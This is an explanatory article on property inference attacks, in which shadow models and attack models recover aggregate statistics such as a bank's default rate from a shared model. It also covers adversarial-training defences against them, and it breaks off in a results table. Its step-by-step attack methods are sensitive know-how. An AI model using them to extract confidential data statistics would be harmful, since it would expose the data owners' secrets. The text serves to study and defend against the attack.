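# Defending shared models against property inference by adversarial training

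## What can a shared model reveal about the data it was trained on?

In a property inference attack, someone who has a trained machine-learning model but not its training data uses the model to work out a statistic of that data, such as the share of women in a medical data set or the share of borrowers who failed to repay a loan. One defence is adversarial training, in which the model's owner simulates an attacker and trains the model to perform its task well while making the simulated attacker guess badly.

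*Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a bank that has trained a telemarketing model on its client records. The model predicts whether a client will buy a financial product, given the client's age, job and credit history. Smaller firms that cannot afford to build such a model would pay to use it, and the marketplace of the software company Databricks lets buyers download a model or send it queries. The bank shares the model but keeps the records. One column of those records marks which clients have defaulted on a loan, and the average of that column is the bank's default rate. A rival could use this rate against the bank, because depositors may start a run if the rate is high and becomes public.

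Yang and colleagues define the protected property $P$ as an aggregate of one column of the training data, $P = \mathrm{AGG}(X_p)$, where $X_p$ is the column and AGG is a function such as the mean. For the bank, $P = \mathrm{mean}(X_{\text{default}})$. The telemarketing model is the target model, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Because these numbers depend on the training records, they can contain traces of $P$ whether or not $P$ is useful for the telemarketing task.

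Other researchers define the property more loosely, and it need not be a column. In 2018 Ganju, Wang and Yang showed that a classifier for smiling faces leaks information about how attractive the people in its training photographs were. They also attacked a classifier that detects Bitcoin mining from a computer's performance counters. They could infer whether the machines that produced its training logs had patches for two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, information that would help someone planning a break-in.

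Two better-known attacks target individuals. In membership inference, the attacker has a person's record and asks whether it was in the training set, which is harmful when being in the set is itself the secret, as with a data set of diabetes patients. In attribute inference, the attacker knows that a person is in the data and tries to fill in a missing field, such as whether a client defaulted. Property inference targets facts about the whole data set, so an attacker who learns that 14% of the bank's clients defaulted still cannot name one of them. Property inference also has other names. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, prefer "distribution inference", Yang and colleagues write "confidential property inference", and some older papers call it "attribute inference".

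### How the attack works

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) devised the attack in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, and most later versions follow the same outline. It relies on the fact that models trained on similar data tend to end up with similar parameters and outputs. When they do, a second model can learn from examples how a model's parameters and outputs relate to its training data. An attacker targeting the bank would proceed as follows.

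1. The attacker gathers auxiliary data, meaning records with the same columns as the bank's but about other people. This is less of a hurdle than it sounds. Yang and colleagues point out that a firm buys a telemarketing model only if it has client data that fit the model, so any buyer already holds suitable records, and public sources can supply more.
2. From the auxiliary data the attacker draws many training sets with known default rates, perhaps 5% in one and 12% in the next, and trains a telemarketing model on each. These are the shadow models. They have the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers) as the target model.
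3. For each shadow model $i$ the attacker writes down a pair $(F_i, P_i)$. $F_i$ is the model information: whatever the attacker will later be able to see of the target model. $P_i$ is the default rate, which the attacker knows from having composed the training set. The attacker then fits an attack model $h_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, to the $N$ pairs by solving
$$\min_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(h_\phi(F_i), P_i\big),$$
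where $\ell$ penalises the gap between the attack model's output and the true rate.
4. The attacker feeds the target model's information $F(\theta)$ into the attack model and reads off the estimate $\hat P = h_\phi(F(\theta))$.

The attack takes a lot of computation because each shadow model, which may take hours to train, supplies only one training example for the attack model. Ganju and colleagues used 800 shadow models for each of the two property values they wanted to tell apart.

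The attack also depends on how closely the shadow models resemble the target. *Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker the target's architecture, learning rate, batch size and number of training rounds so that the shadow models will be similar to it. The attack is harder when the attacker's auxiliary clients differ greatly from the bank's clients, because the attack model has then learned its pattern from a different population.

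### Parameters or answers

The contents of $F(\theta)$ depend on how the bank shares its model. If buyers download it, the attacker has white-box access and can read every parameter. If buyers can only query it, the attacker has black-box access, and $F(\theta)$ becomes the list of the model's outputs on a fixed set of queries. The attacker sends the same queries to every shadow model so that the lists are comparable. Yang and colleagues credit Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2021) with extending the attack to black-box access, which matters more as firms grow reluctant to share parameters.

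Some black-box attacks take very little computation. Suri and Evans describe a "loss test" that needs no shadow models. The attacker prepares two batches of labelled records, one for each candidate value of the property, checks which batch the target model predicts more accurately, and guesses that the training data resembled that batch. The test fails when one batch is easier to predict than the other. Their "threshold test" corrects for this by training 50 models for each candidate value and finding the accuracy level that best separates the two groups of models.

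White-box access gives the attacker more information but also creates a difficulty, because different parameter lists can describe the same function. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass on the result. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer and sends output to all neurons in the next, so the neurons' order is arbitrary. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons. The first multiplies the input by 1 and passes the result to the output with weight 3, and the second multiplies the input by 2 and passes the result on with weight 5. The parameter list is (1, 3, 2, 5). Swapping the neurons changes the list to (2, 5, 1, 3), but the network still computes the same function.

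A realistic network has an enormous number of equivalent parameter lists. Berthold (2025), in *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, copies the target network of Ganju and colleagues, which has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. These neurons can be ordered in $32! \times 16! \times 8!$ ways, or about $2 \times 10^{53}$. Each shadow model starts from random parameters and ends up with its own arbitrary ordering. An attack model that reads the parameters as a plain list would have to learn that all these orderings are equivalent, and a few hundred examples are far too few for that.

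Ganju and colleagues removed the problem by treating each layer as an unordered set of neurons. Their attack model processes a layer $S$ in the form
$$\rho\Big(\sum_{x \in S} \varphi(x)\Big).$$
A small network $\varphi$ turns each neuron's weights and bias into a short vector, and the attack model adds the vectors up, so the order of the neurons does not affect the result. Each layer has its own $\varphi$. From the second layer onwards, $\varphi$ also takes in the vectors of the previous layer, because a weight means little unless one knows what it multiplies. A final network $\rho$ takes the layer sums side by side as input and outputs the guess. In Berthold's version, each of four layers is reduced to eight numbers, so $\rho$ has 32 inputs. One can instead sort the neurons into a standard order or represent the network as a graph. *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent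 designs* (Ganju, 2018) compared all three approaches and found sets the most effective.

### Measuring success against chance

An attack model always outputs something, so a guess on its own proves nothing. Suri and Evans made "success" precise with a game between a trainer and an attacker. Both know a general distribution $\mathcal D$ of records and two ways of altering it, $\mathcal G_0$ and $\mathcal G_1$. For the bank, $\mathcal G_0(\mathcal D)$ could be a client population with a 10% default rate and $\mathcal G_1(\mathcal D)$ one with 20%. The trainer picks $b \in \{0,1\}$ at random, draws a training set from $\mathcal G_b(\mathcal D)$, trains a model on it and gives the attacker the model. The attacker answers with a guess $\hat b$. The attacker's advantage is
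$$\mathrm{Adv} = \big|\Pr[\hat b = 1 \mid b = 1] - \Pr[\hat b = 1 \mid b = 0]\big|.$$

Suppose the two play 200 rounds, 100 with each population. The attacker answers "20%" in 75 of the rounds where 20% is right and in 35 of the rounds where 10% is right. The attacker is correct 75 + 65 = 140 times, a success rate of 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The advantage is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. An attacker who always answered "20%" would be right 50% of the time and have an advantage of zero.

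The game concerns the population the training set came from, while the bank worries about the training set itself. With many records, this difference is small. In a random sample of 100,000 clients from a population with a 10% default rate, the sample's rate will typically be within about 0.1 percentage points of 10%.

How much a 70% success rate reveals depends on how far apart the two proportions are. Suri and Evans therefore convert a success rate $\omega$ into the number of records the attacker would have to draw directly from the training population to do as well. For two proportions $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1$, their formula is
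$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log \max\left(\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1}, \frac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_0}\right)}.$$
A 95% success rate is equivalent to 2.4 records when the proportions are 50% and 100%, and to 42 records when they are 50% and 52%. The bank example comes to about 1.5 records.

That last figure understates how much the bank's model leaks. The formula uses an upper bound on what the best statistical test could achieve with $n$ records, and the bound is loose when the two proportions are close, so $n_{\text{leaked}}$ is only a lower limit. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution shows that telling a 10% default rate from a 20% one with 70% success takes 15 records. The best rule is to answer "20%" on seeing three or more defaults. Suri and Evans conclude that most of their two-way attacks do worse than the best test on a random sample of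 two records, but because the bound is loose, the attacks may well have extracted more than that.

The game also gives the attacker two candidate values, which a real attacker may not have. Suri and Evans therefore trained attack models to output the proportion directly, and the results varied widely between models. For a model that estimates age from X-rays of hands, the attack recovered the share of female patients with a mean squared error of 0.001, which corresponds to being off by roughly three percentage points. Always answering "half" would have given a mean squared error of about 0.04. For an income-prediction model trained on US census records, the attack on the share of white people had a mean squared error of 0.091, compared with 0.1 for always answering "half". A bank has no obvious way to tell which of these cases its own model resembles without running the attack on it.

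### From 2013 to 2025

Ateniese and colleagues were motivated by trade secrets. If a competitor's speech recogniser works better than yours and uses the same published algorithm, the difference must lie in its training set, and they wanted to find out what was in it. They first attacked a speech recogniser built from hidden Markov models, a statistical method for sequences. They tried to infer whether all its training speakers had Indian accents, although the data had no field for accent. Their attack model was a simple decision tree. Its "Indian" predictions were correct 75% of the time, and 95% after they restricted it to the five most informative speech sounds.

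The second target classifier told web traffic from other network traffic. Ateniese and colleagues trained 70 of these classifiers, half with web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and half with no Google search traffic, and the attack model separated the two kinds with about 95% precision. Both scores count parts of a classifier, single speech sounds in the first case and single stored data points in the second, so they are not the per-model success rates used in the game. Ateniese and colleagues also acknowledge that they used strongly skewed training sets, which a vendor would be unlikely to ship.

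Ganju and colleagues brought the attack to neural networks in 2018 and reported much higher accuracy. On census data, 97% of the time their attack could tell whether a training set had 38% or 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced that result, then gave the attacker and the trainer separate records and made the two kinds of training set equal in size and mix of labels. Accuracy fell to 62%, so most of the attack's original success seems to have come from detecting something other than the share of women. The simple threshold test scored 63% under the same conditions, slightly better than the elaborate white-box attack. On a model that detects botnets in network graphs, the attack was almost perfect after training on only ten models when the attacker and trainer shared records, but fell to about 51% when their records were separate. Testing a defence against an attack without these controls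 may therefore measure how well it hides something other than the intended property.

Other attacks assume that the attacker takes part in training. When several parties train a model together, one of them can infer properties of the others' data from the model updates. In *Property Inference from Poisoning*, Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar consider an attacker who controls part of the training data and plants records in it to increase the leakage. Northeastern University's *SNAP* combines such planted records with queries to the finished model, partly to reduce the number of shadow models needed. A bank can rule out these attackers if it trains alone on its own records, but not if it pools data with other banks.

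Ordinary attackers, too, can now train shadow models with less computation. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, October 2025) presents SHAPOOL, which trains many shadow models at once inside one larger network. Each layer holds several interchangeable blocks, and choosing one block per layer gives a route from input to output that serves as a shadow model. Two blocks in each of four layers give $2^4 = 16$ routes. Because routes share blocks, training one also partly trains others. The routes would otherwise be too similar, so the method adds penalties that push them apart, then briefly trains the selected routes further so that they behave more like independent models.

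Bai and colleagues built SHAPOOL mainly for membership inference, but they also tested it on property inference with census data in the black-box setting. It cut the time needed to build the shadow models from 12.8 hours to 0.9. In telling a 5% share of Black people from a 15% share, the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time with ordinary shadow models and 84.4% with SHAPOOL's shared ones. In telling 30% women from 50% women, the rates were 51% and 52%, barely better than chance. SHAPOOL makes the attack faster but no more accurate, and it needs more auxiliary data than the ordinary method. Still, a defender can no longer count on the time needed to build shadow models to keep attackers away, and the shares in the race test are about as small and as close together as plausible default rates.

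Berthold's thesis of the same year extends the set-based attack to give finer answers. Most attacks since 2013 had answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether women made up more than half of the training data. Berthold's version distinguishes as many as 20 bands, which is closer to what a competitor of the bank would want to know.

### Why differential privacy misses the target

Differential privacy, the standard tool for protecting people in a data set, is a guarantee about a randomised procedure $M$, such as a training algorithm with added noise. For any two data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in a single record, and any result $t$,
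$$\Pr[M(D_1) = t] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D_2) = t].$$
When $\varepsilon$ is small, the result is almost equally likely with or without any given client's record, so nobody can learn much about that client from it, which is the right guarantee against membership inference.

The default rate barely depends on any single client. If the bank has 100,000 clients, moving the rate from 10% to 20% means changing 10,000 records, and applying the guarantee once for each change yields a factor of $e^{10{,}000\,\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, or even 0.01, this factor is so large that the guarantee doesn't prevent an attacker from telling the two rates apart. The bank could even publish its default rate with very little noise and still satisfy differential privacy. One client shifts the rate by at most 1/100,000, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ the standard method adds noise of about 0.001 percentage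 points. The bank's secret is an aggregate statistic, and Suri and Evans note that most differentially private methods are meant to keep such statistics as accurate as possible while protecting individual records.

The bank could add enough noise to hide the whole group. To bring the factor for 10,000 records down to $e$, it would need $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Noise on the published default rate would then be about 10 percentage points, enough to make 10% hard to distinguish from 20%. But a training algorithm with the same guarantee would also have to obscure every other pattern of that size in the data, including the ones that make the telemarketing model worth buying.

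Ateniese and colleagues made a similar argument in 2013. They reasoned that noise added during training has to be mild enough for the model to learn its task, and that the information that survives this noise is enough for the attacker. They tested this on a traffic classifier that groups similar data points around centres, training it with and without differential privacy. In both versions, the centres were in visibly different places depending on whether the training data included Google traffic. They show this in a plot but give no success rate, so it is hard to tell from the experiment how much noise would remove the difference. Stock and colleagues, summarising later work, write that differential privacy lowers the success of property inference only slightly.

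## How is the defence set up as a game between provider and attacker?

Unlike differential privacy, which adds noise regardless of which fact the bank wants to hide, adversarial training targets that fact. Stock and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "adversarial training". In the better-known one, a developer trains a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes, such as photographs with a few changed pixels, so that it learns to classify them correctly. In the other, which is the only one that applies to property inference, the developer trains a model against a second model that acts as its opponent. Generative adversarial networks use such an opponent to produce more realistic images, and privacy defences use one to make an inference attack fail.

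Defences against altered inputs and against property inference also need different measures of success. An attacker who alters inputs wants the model to perform badly, so the lowest accuracy they can force is enough to measure the defence. An attacker who wants the bank's default rate doesn't care how well the telemarketing model works, so the bank has to track both the attacker's success and the accuracy it gives up to reduce it.

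### The game began with membership inference

The defence got its present form in Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*. They argued that a defence built against one particular attack will eventually fail, because the attacker can study the finished model and adapt. The provider should instead prepare for the strongest attack on the very model it is about to release. They wrote this as

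$$\min_f \Big( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h G_f(h) \Big).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $L_D(f)$ is its average loss on the training data $D$. The attack model $h$ takes a record, its label and the classifier's output, and estimates the probability that the record was in $D$. Its gain $G_f(h)$ is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer.

The algorithm alternates between training the attack model and training the classifier. The attack model first takes $k$ training steps, each on a batch of training records and an equally large batch of "reference" records, which come from the same population but are not used to train the classifier. The classifier then takes one step on fresh training records. This step lowers both its prediction loss and the probability the attack model assigns to those records having been in the training set.

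On a data set of shopping records, ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 80.1%, and the membership attack was right 67.6% of the time. With $\lambda = 3$, test accuracy fell to 76.5% and attack accuracy to 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 lowered attack accuracy by only one more point, while test accuracy fell to 70.1%. On hospital discharge records, attack accuracy fell from 63% to 51% and test accuracy from 51.9% to 47.5%. A plain penalty on large parameters could also reduce attack accuracy on the shopping data to 50.6%, but test accuracy then fell to 32.1%.

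The number of reference records also mattered. With 1,000 instead of 20,000, the attack on the shopping data still succeeded 59.2% of the time. *Inf2Guard* (Noorbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) retested the defence on the shopping data and got similar figures, with 75% test accuracy and 51% attack accuracy. Other researchers have since found stronger attacks on models defended this way, but the form of the objective is still used.

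A single classifier supplies far fewer labelled examples for property inference than for membership inference. In membership inference, every record is an example for the attack model, so a classifier with 20,000 training records and 20,000 reference records supplies 40,000 examples. In property inference, the same classifier supplies only one, because the property describes the whole training set. The bank has one telemarketing model and one default rate, so its simulated attacker has to learn from shadow models.

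### The objective, term by term

For property inference the game becomes

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \Big[ L_T(\theta) - \gamma\, L_P(\theta, \phi) \Big], \qquad L_P(\theta,\phi) = \ell\big(h_\phi(F(\theta)), P\big).$$

The task loss $L_T(\theta)$ measures how badly the telemarketing model predicts which clients will buy. The attack loss $L_P$ measures how far the attack model's estimate of the default rate is from the true rate. The leakage weight $\gamma$ sets how much the bank cares about $L_P$ relative to $L_T$.

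The attacker controls only $\phi$, which appears only in the attack loss. Because this loss is subtracted, the attacker can raise the bracket only by guessing better. The bank controls $\theta$ and lowers the bracket by predicting sales well and making the attacker's guess worse.

To take a step, the bank needs to know how a small change in its model would change the attacker's error. The chain rule gives the answer in three factors:

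$$\nabla_\theta L_P = \Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \Big(\frac{\partial h_\phi}{\partial F}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_\phi}.$$

From right to left, these are the effect of the guess on the attack loss, the effect of the model information on the guess, and the effect of the parameters on the model information. This also works for black-box sharing, where the attacker sees only the answers to a set of queries, because the bank owns the model and can compute how each answer depends on $\theta$.

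The bank trains as usual when $\gamma = 0$. If $\gamma$ is very large, the bank might as well share a model that gives every client the same score, which would leak nothing but be useless to buyers.

Papers define the weight differently, so published values need converting before they can be compared. Yang and colleagues maximise $L_P - \lambda L_T$ with $\lambda = 0.3$ by default. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives $\gamma = 1/0.3 \approx 3.3$. Noorbakhsh and colleagues put $\lambda$ on the attack loss and $1 - \lambda$ on the task loss, so $\gamma = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$, and their frequent choice of $\lambda = 0.75$ gives $\gamma = 3$. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the protection in their notation but weakens it in Yang and colleagues' notation. Even after conversion, equal values of $\gamma$ may not give equal protection, because the two losses have different scales in different experiments.

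Most of this work concerns classifiers. *QuanText* (2026) still describes existing defences against property inference in terms of classifiers, and *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) says it is unclear how a defence guided by an attack model would carry over to black-box attacks on fine-tuned language models.

### What a perfect attacker would make the provider minimise

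Suppose $P$ can take a finite number of values, such as 10% and 20%, and the attack model gives each value a probability $q_\phi(p \mid F)$. Let $\ell$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Suppose also that many banks train models in the same way on different data, so that both $P$ and the model information $F = F(\theta)$ vary at random. The average attack loss then splits into two parts:

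$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\phi(P \mid F)\big] = H(P \mid F) + \mathbb{E}_F\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid F) \,\|\, q_\phi(\cdot \mid F)\big) \Big].$$

The conditional entropy $H(P \mid F)$ is the uncertainty about the default rate that remains after making the best possible use of $F$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the attack model's probabilities are from the correct probabilities given $F$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree.

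An attacker with no limits on computing power, data or the shape of $h_\phi$ would make the second part zero, so the lowest possible attack loss is $H(P \mid F)$. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016) proves the same result for a classifier whose output should not depend on an unwanted quantity.

The mutual information between $P$ and $F$ is the amount by which seeing $F$ reduces uncertainty about $P$, so $I(P;F) = H(P) - H(P \mid F)$. Substituting this into the objective gives

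$$\min_\theta \Big[ L_T(\theta) + \gamma\, I\big(P; F(\theta)\big) \Big] - \gamma H(P).$$

The last term depends only on how default rates vary between banks, so the choice of $\theta$ cannot change it. Against a perfect attacker, the provider therefore minimises its task loss plus $\gamma$ times the information the model carries about the default rate.

If rates of 10% and 20% are equally likely, $H(P)$ is 1 bit. An ideal attacker who is 90% sure of every guess, and right 90% of the time, has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the model leaks 0.53 bits. At 70% the leak is 0.12 bits, and at 50% it is zero.

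Noorbakhsh and colleagues go the other way. They start from mutual information as the thing to minimise, and arrive at the game because mutual information is usually too hard to compute directly. The defence of Nasr and colleagues comes out as a special case. They also prove that no attacker can guess a binary property with a success rate above

$$1 - \frac{H(P \mid F)}{2 \log_2\big(6 / H(P \mid F)\big)}.$$

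This guarantee is weak. When the model leaks nothing and $H(P \mid F) = 1$, the formula allows a success rate of 81%, although the true ceiling is 50%. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a tighter bound. For a binary property with 0.88 bits of uncertainty left, it limits every attacker's success rate to 70%, compared with 84% from the formula above.

Either bound needs the true value of $H(P \mid F)$, which a provider can only estimate with an attack model of its own.

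### When the attacker falls short

No simulated attacker is perfect, so the attack loss the bank observes is $H(P \mid F)$ plus some positive gap. The bank tries to raise this sum, which it can do by widening the gap. Suppose the sign of one weight in the telemarketing model and the size of another each reveal the default rate, but the attack model uses only the sign. If the bank's training scrambles the sign, the attack loss rises to that of a coin flip, but $H(P \mid F)$ hardly changes because anyone who checks the other weight can still read off the rate.

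*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) attributes part of the error in adversarial training to adversaries that do not reach the lowest possible loss, and suggests training them for longer. The algorithm of Nasr and colleagues takes $k$ attacker steps for each classifier step, which serves the same purpose. Property unlearning lacks this safeguard because it trains against a fixed attack model.

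The derivation has a second problem, which would remain even with a perfect attacker. It averages over many banks, but a real bank has one default rate, say 14%. A constant has no entropy, so its mutual information with any model is zero, even when the rate is easy to infer from the model.

Formal definitions of the attack avoid this by making the property random. Suri and Evans define their game this way, as do *SoK* (2022), which casts privacy attacks as games, and Northeastern University's *SNAP*. Under these definitions, leakage is a feature of the provider's whole training procedure, including the defence, and one finished model is a single draw from it. To measure the leakage, the bank would have to run the procedure on many data sets with different default rates and attack all the resulting models.

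In Noorbakhsh and colleagues' setting, the averages really exist. They protect an encoder, a network that turns records into lists of numbers for other models to use. They draw many small data sets with different shares of women from a large reference set, and train a single encoder on all of them while an attack model predicts each share from the encoder's output. The encoder is therefore trained on many values of the property, whereas the bank's parameters $\theta$, which the attacker sees directly or through answers computed from them, are trained on only one. The information-theoretic objective describes the bank's aim, but the loss the bank computes is the error of one attack model on one target model.

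### What should the attacker be made to guess?

The objective above rewards the bank for raising the attacker's error, and Yang and colleagues use it in this form. This reward has no upper limit. An attack model that gives the true rate a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit. The loss rises to 3.3 bits at 10% and 6.6 bits at 1%, so the bank keeps gaining as the attacker becomes more confidently wrong.

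For a binary property, an attacker who is usually wrong can learn as much as one who is usually right. Suppose the default rate is either 10% or 20%, with equal probability, and an attacker guesses correctly 90% of the time in either case. The attacker says "20%" 90% of the time when the rate is 20% and 10% of the time when it is 10%, an advantage of 0.8. If a defence pushes the success rate down to 10%, those two percentages swap and the advantage is still $|0.1 - 0.9| = 0.8$. Anyone who knows the guesses are usually wrong can reverse each one and be right 90% of the time. The attacker extracts 0.53 bits at either success rate. The best possible result for the bank is a success rate of 50%.

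When the property has more than two possible values, reversing a wrong guess no longer reveals the true one, but systematic errors still leak information. If the rate falls into one of three equally likely bands and the attacker always picks a wrong one, each guess rules out a band, which removes 0.58 of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

An attacker must discover the reversal before exploiting it. A defence-aware attacker can discover it by applying the defence to some shadow models and checking its guesses on them. Treating a lower attacker success rate as always better hides this problem. Yang and colleagues score binary attacks this way, although the average rates they report for their full method stay above one half, at 55% with white-box access and 52% with black-box access.

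One remedy is to aim for an undecided attacker. Stock and colleagues did this in 2022 with property unlearning. If the attack model outputs probabilities of 0.923 and 0.077 for two values of a property, they adjust the target model until the output is close to 0.5 and 0.5, or to $1/k$ each for $k$ values. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, had made a similar change to an image encoder that hides a personal attribute. Their encoder minimises

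$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(\cdot \mid F) \,\|\, U\big),$$

where $U$ gives every value the same probability. This is the same as maximising the entropy of the attacker's answer.

They illustrate the benefit with three classes. In the bank example, suppose the true default rate lies in the first of three bands. One attack model gives the bands probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another gives each band 0.33. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability given to the true band, so it is the same for both outputs. But the attacker can learn from the first output that the middle band is unlikely, and learns nothing from the uniform one.

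A uniform output means "no information" only if the attacker had no reason to favour any value beforehand. A uniform target therefore suits an attack model trained on equal numbers of shadow models for each value. If nine banks in ten have default rates below 5%, an attacker who knows this and has learned nothing from the model should still put the probability of a rate below 5% at 90%, and the bank would want the attack model to output that probability.

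The remaining option is to steer the attacker towards a false answer. Stock, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Property Inference as a Regression Problem*, add a decoy value to the target model's loss:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{mse}(y_{\text{true}}, y_{\text{pred}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{mse}(P_{\text{decoy}}, \hat P).$$

The first term is the mean squared error on the task, and the second is the squared distance between the attacker's guess $\hat P$ and a decoy value the provider chose in advance. The idea is adapted from a method for making decision-tree models fair. It suits an attack that estimates a proportion directly, where there is no list of candidate values to spread probability over. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when the attacker's guess equals the decoy.

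A bank's choice of decoy must not depend on its real default rate. If each bank picks a decoy ten percentage points above its real rate, the attacker can subtract ten to recover it. But if every bank steers the attacker towards 5%, an output of 5% doesn't reveal any bank's real rate. A fixed decoy and the uniform target both prevent the attacker from inverting the guess, because the bank pushes the output to the same place whatever its real rate is. Neither limits what a different attack model could find.

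### Who moves first, and what each side optimises

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The min-max objective is zero-sum because one player tries to increase the bracketed expression and the other tries to decrease it. Replacing the attacker's error with the uniform target or a decoy means the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. The attacker still tries to guess correctly, but the provider now tries to make the guess uninformative or equal to the decoy value of 5%, which is not quite the opposite goal.

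The order of moves matters even in a zero-sum game. Suppose the bank can choose between two training procedures, one that makes a weight positive when the default rate is 20% and negative when it is 10%, and one that does the reverse. The attacker guesses the default rate from the sign and can read it either way. If the attacker has to commit to a reading first, the bank can pick the procedure that makes every guess wrong, but if the bank chooses first and the attacker learns its choice, every guess is right. To limit the attacker to 50% accuracy in both cases, the bank has to choose the procedure by coin toss and keep the result secret.

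In general,

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta \big[L_T - \gamma L_P\big] \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_\phi \big[L_T - \gamma L_P\big],$$

and since the bank wants the bracket to be low, it does no better, and often worse, by moving first. Model sharing puts it in exactly that position. Once a buyer has downloaded the model, the bank cannot change that copy, and the buyer can take months to design an attack on it. Training against a fixed attacker gets the order backwards, because the simulated attacker commits first and the bank responds.

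A leader-follower game, also called a bilevel problem, writes the realistic order into the mathematics. The bank chooses $\theta$ knowing that the attacker will respond with the best available $\phi$:

$$\min_\theta \big[ L_T(\theta) - \gamma L_P(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \big] \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L_A(\phi, \theta).$$

If the attacker's own loss $L_A$ is the same as $L_P$, this is the min-max game again. In property inference the two must differ, because minimising $L_P$ requires knowing $P$, which the attacker is trying to find out. Giving $P$ to the simulated attacker would not help the bank either. The attack model would learn to output 14% for any input, and its loss would be zero. Because its guess would no longer depend on $F(\theta)$, the bank would get no gradient to train on.

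The attacker therefore trains on shadow models, whose default rates are known. In the version of Yang and colleagues,

$$L_A(\phi, \theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(\theta)\, \ell\big(h_\phi(F_i), P_i\big),$$

with larger weights $w_i$ for shadow models that resemble the target. The hope is that an attack model which does well on close relatives of the target will also do well on the target itself. When it doesn't, both players can be content at once. The attack model may have a loss of 0.2 bits on the shadow models, which pleases the attacker, and 2 bits on the bank's model, which pleases the bank. That cannot happen in a zero-sum game, and it leaves room for a real attacker with better shadow models to succeed where the simulated one failed.

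Separate losses also change the bank's gradient. Changing $\theta$ affects the attacker's error directly, and also indirectly, because the attacker will respond with a different $\phi$:

$$\frac{d L_P}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L_P}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{\partial \phi^*}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L_P}{\partial \phi}.$$

When the attacker minimises $L_P$, $\partial L_P / \partial \phi$ is zero at the attacker's best response, so the second term vanishes and the bank can treat the attack model as fixed during its own step. When the attacker minimises $L_A$ instead, the second term generally remains, and the bank needs second derivatives of the attacker's loss to compute it. Yang and colleagues include such a correction in the gradient they use for their convergence proof.

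## What happens when the provider trains against a fixed attacker?

A fixed attacker is an attack model that the provider trains once, before defending its own model, and never updates. It is the simplest attacker to train against, because the provider needs only one set of shadow models and one attack model. A research group at the University of Hamburg tested this defence twice, first against white-box attacks and then, with colleagues in Leipzig, against black-box attacks. Both times, the defence almost completely defeated the attack model used to train it, but other attack models still recovered much of the hidden information.

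### Property unlearning

In *Property Unlearning*, Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022) apply the uniform target to a model that has already been trained.

1. The bank trains shadow models on subsets of its own records, chosen to have each candidate default rate, and fits a white-box attack model to them. An outside attacker has to approximate the bank's data, but the bank has the real thing, so it can easily build an attack model that is more than 99% accurate.
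2. It feeds the telemarketing model's parameters into the attack model, which returns probabilities $Y_1, \dots, Y_k$ for the $k$ candidate rates. The largest gap between any of these and an even split, $u = \max_i |Y_i - 1/k|$, measures how much the attack model can tell. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, $u$ is 0.2.
3. It computes how to change the parameters so that every $Y_i$ moves towards $1/k$, and takes a step in that direction.
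4. If $u$ has fallen, the bank keeps the new parameters. Otherwise it discards them, halves the step size and tries again.
5. It stops when $u$ is close to zero.

This usually took between 2 and 20 rounds and less than half a minute. Training the shadow models took far longer. One image classifier took about five minutes, so training 2,000 one after another would take about a week.

The algorithm does not use the task loss, so it relies on starting from a good model and staying close to it. Large steps are therefore harmful even when they reduce $u$. Suppose the attack model's probability for one value starts at 0.7 and then goes to 0.35, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.51. Each step brings it closer to 0.5, but the parameters swing back and forth needlessly. Stock and colleagues therefore added a rule that the probability must stay on the same side of 0.5 until it nearly reaches 0.5, as in 0.7, 0.65, 0.6,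 0.55, 0.51.

A different problem arises when the attack model is completely certain. Its output is then exactly 1, and small changes to the target model don't affect that output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to change the target model. Stock and colleagues got around this by reversing the sign of a random 0.2% of the target model's weights, which usually reduced accuracy by less than 2 to 4 percentage points, and then continued as normal.

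They tested the method on three data sets, with 2,000 shadow models and 2,000 target models for each.

| Data set | Task | Property to hide | Attack accuracy before the defence | Average loss of task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | Whether the training images had added noise | 100% | 0.6 points |
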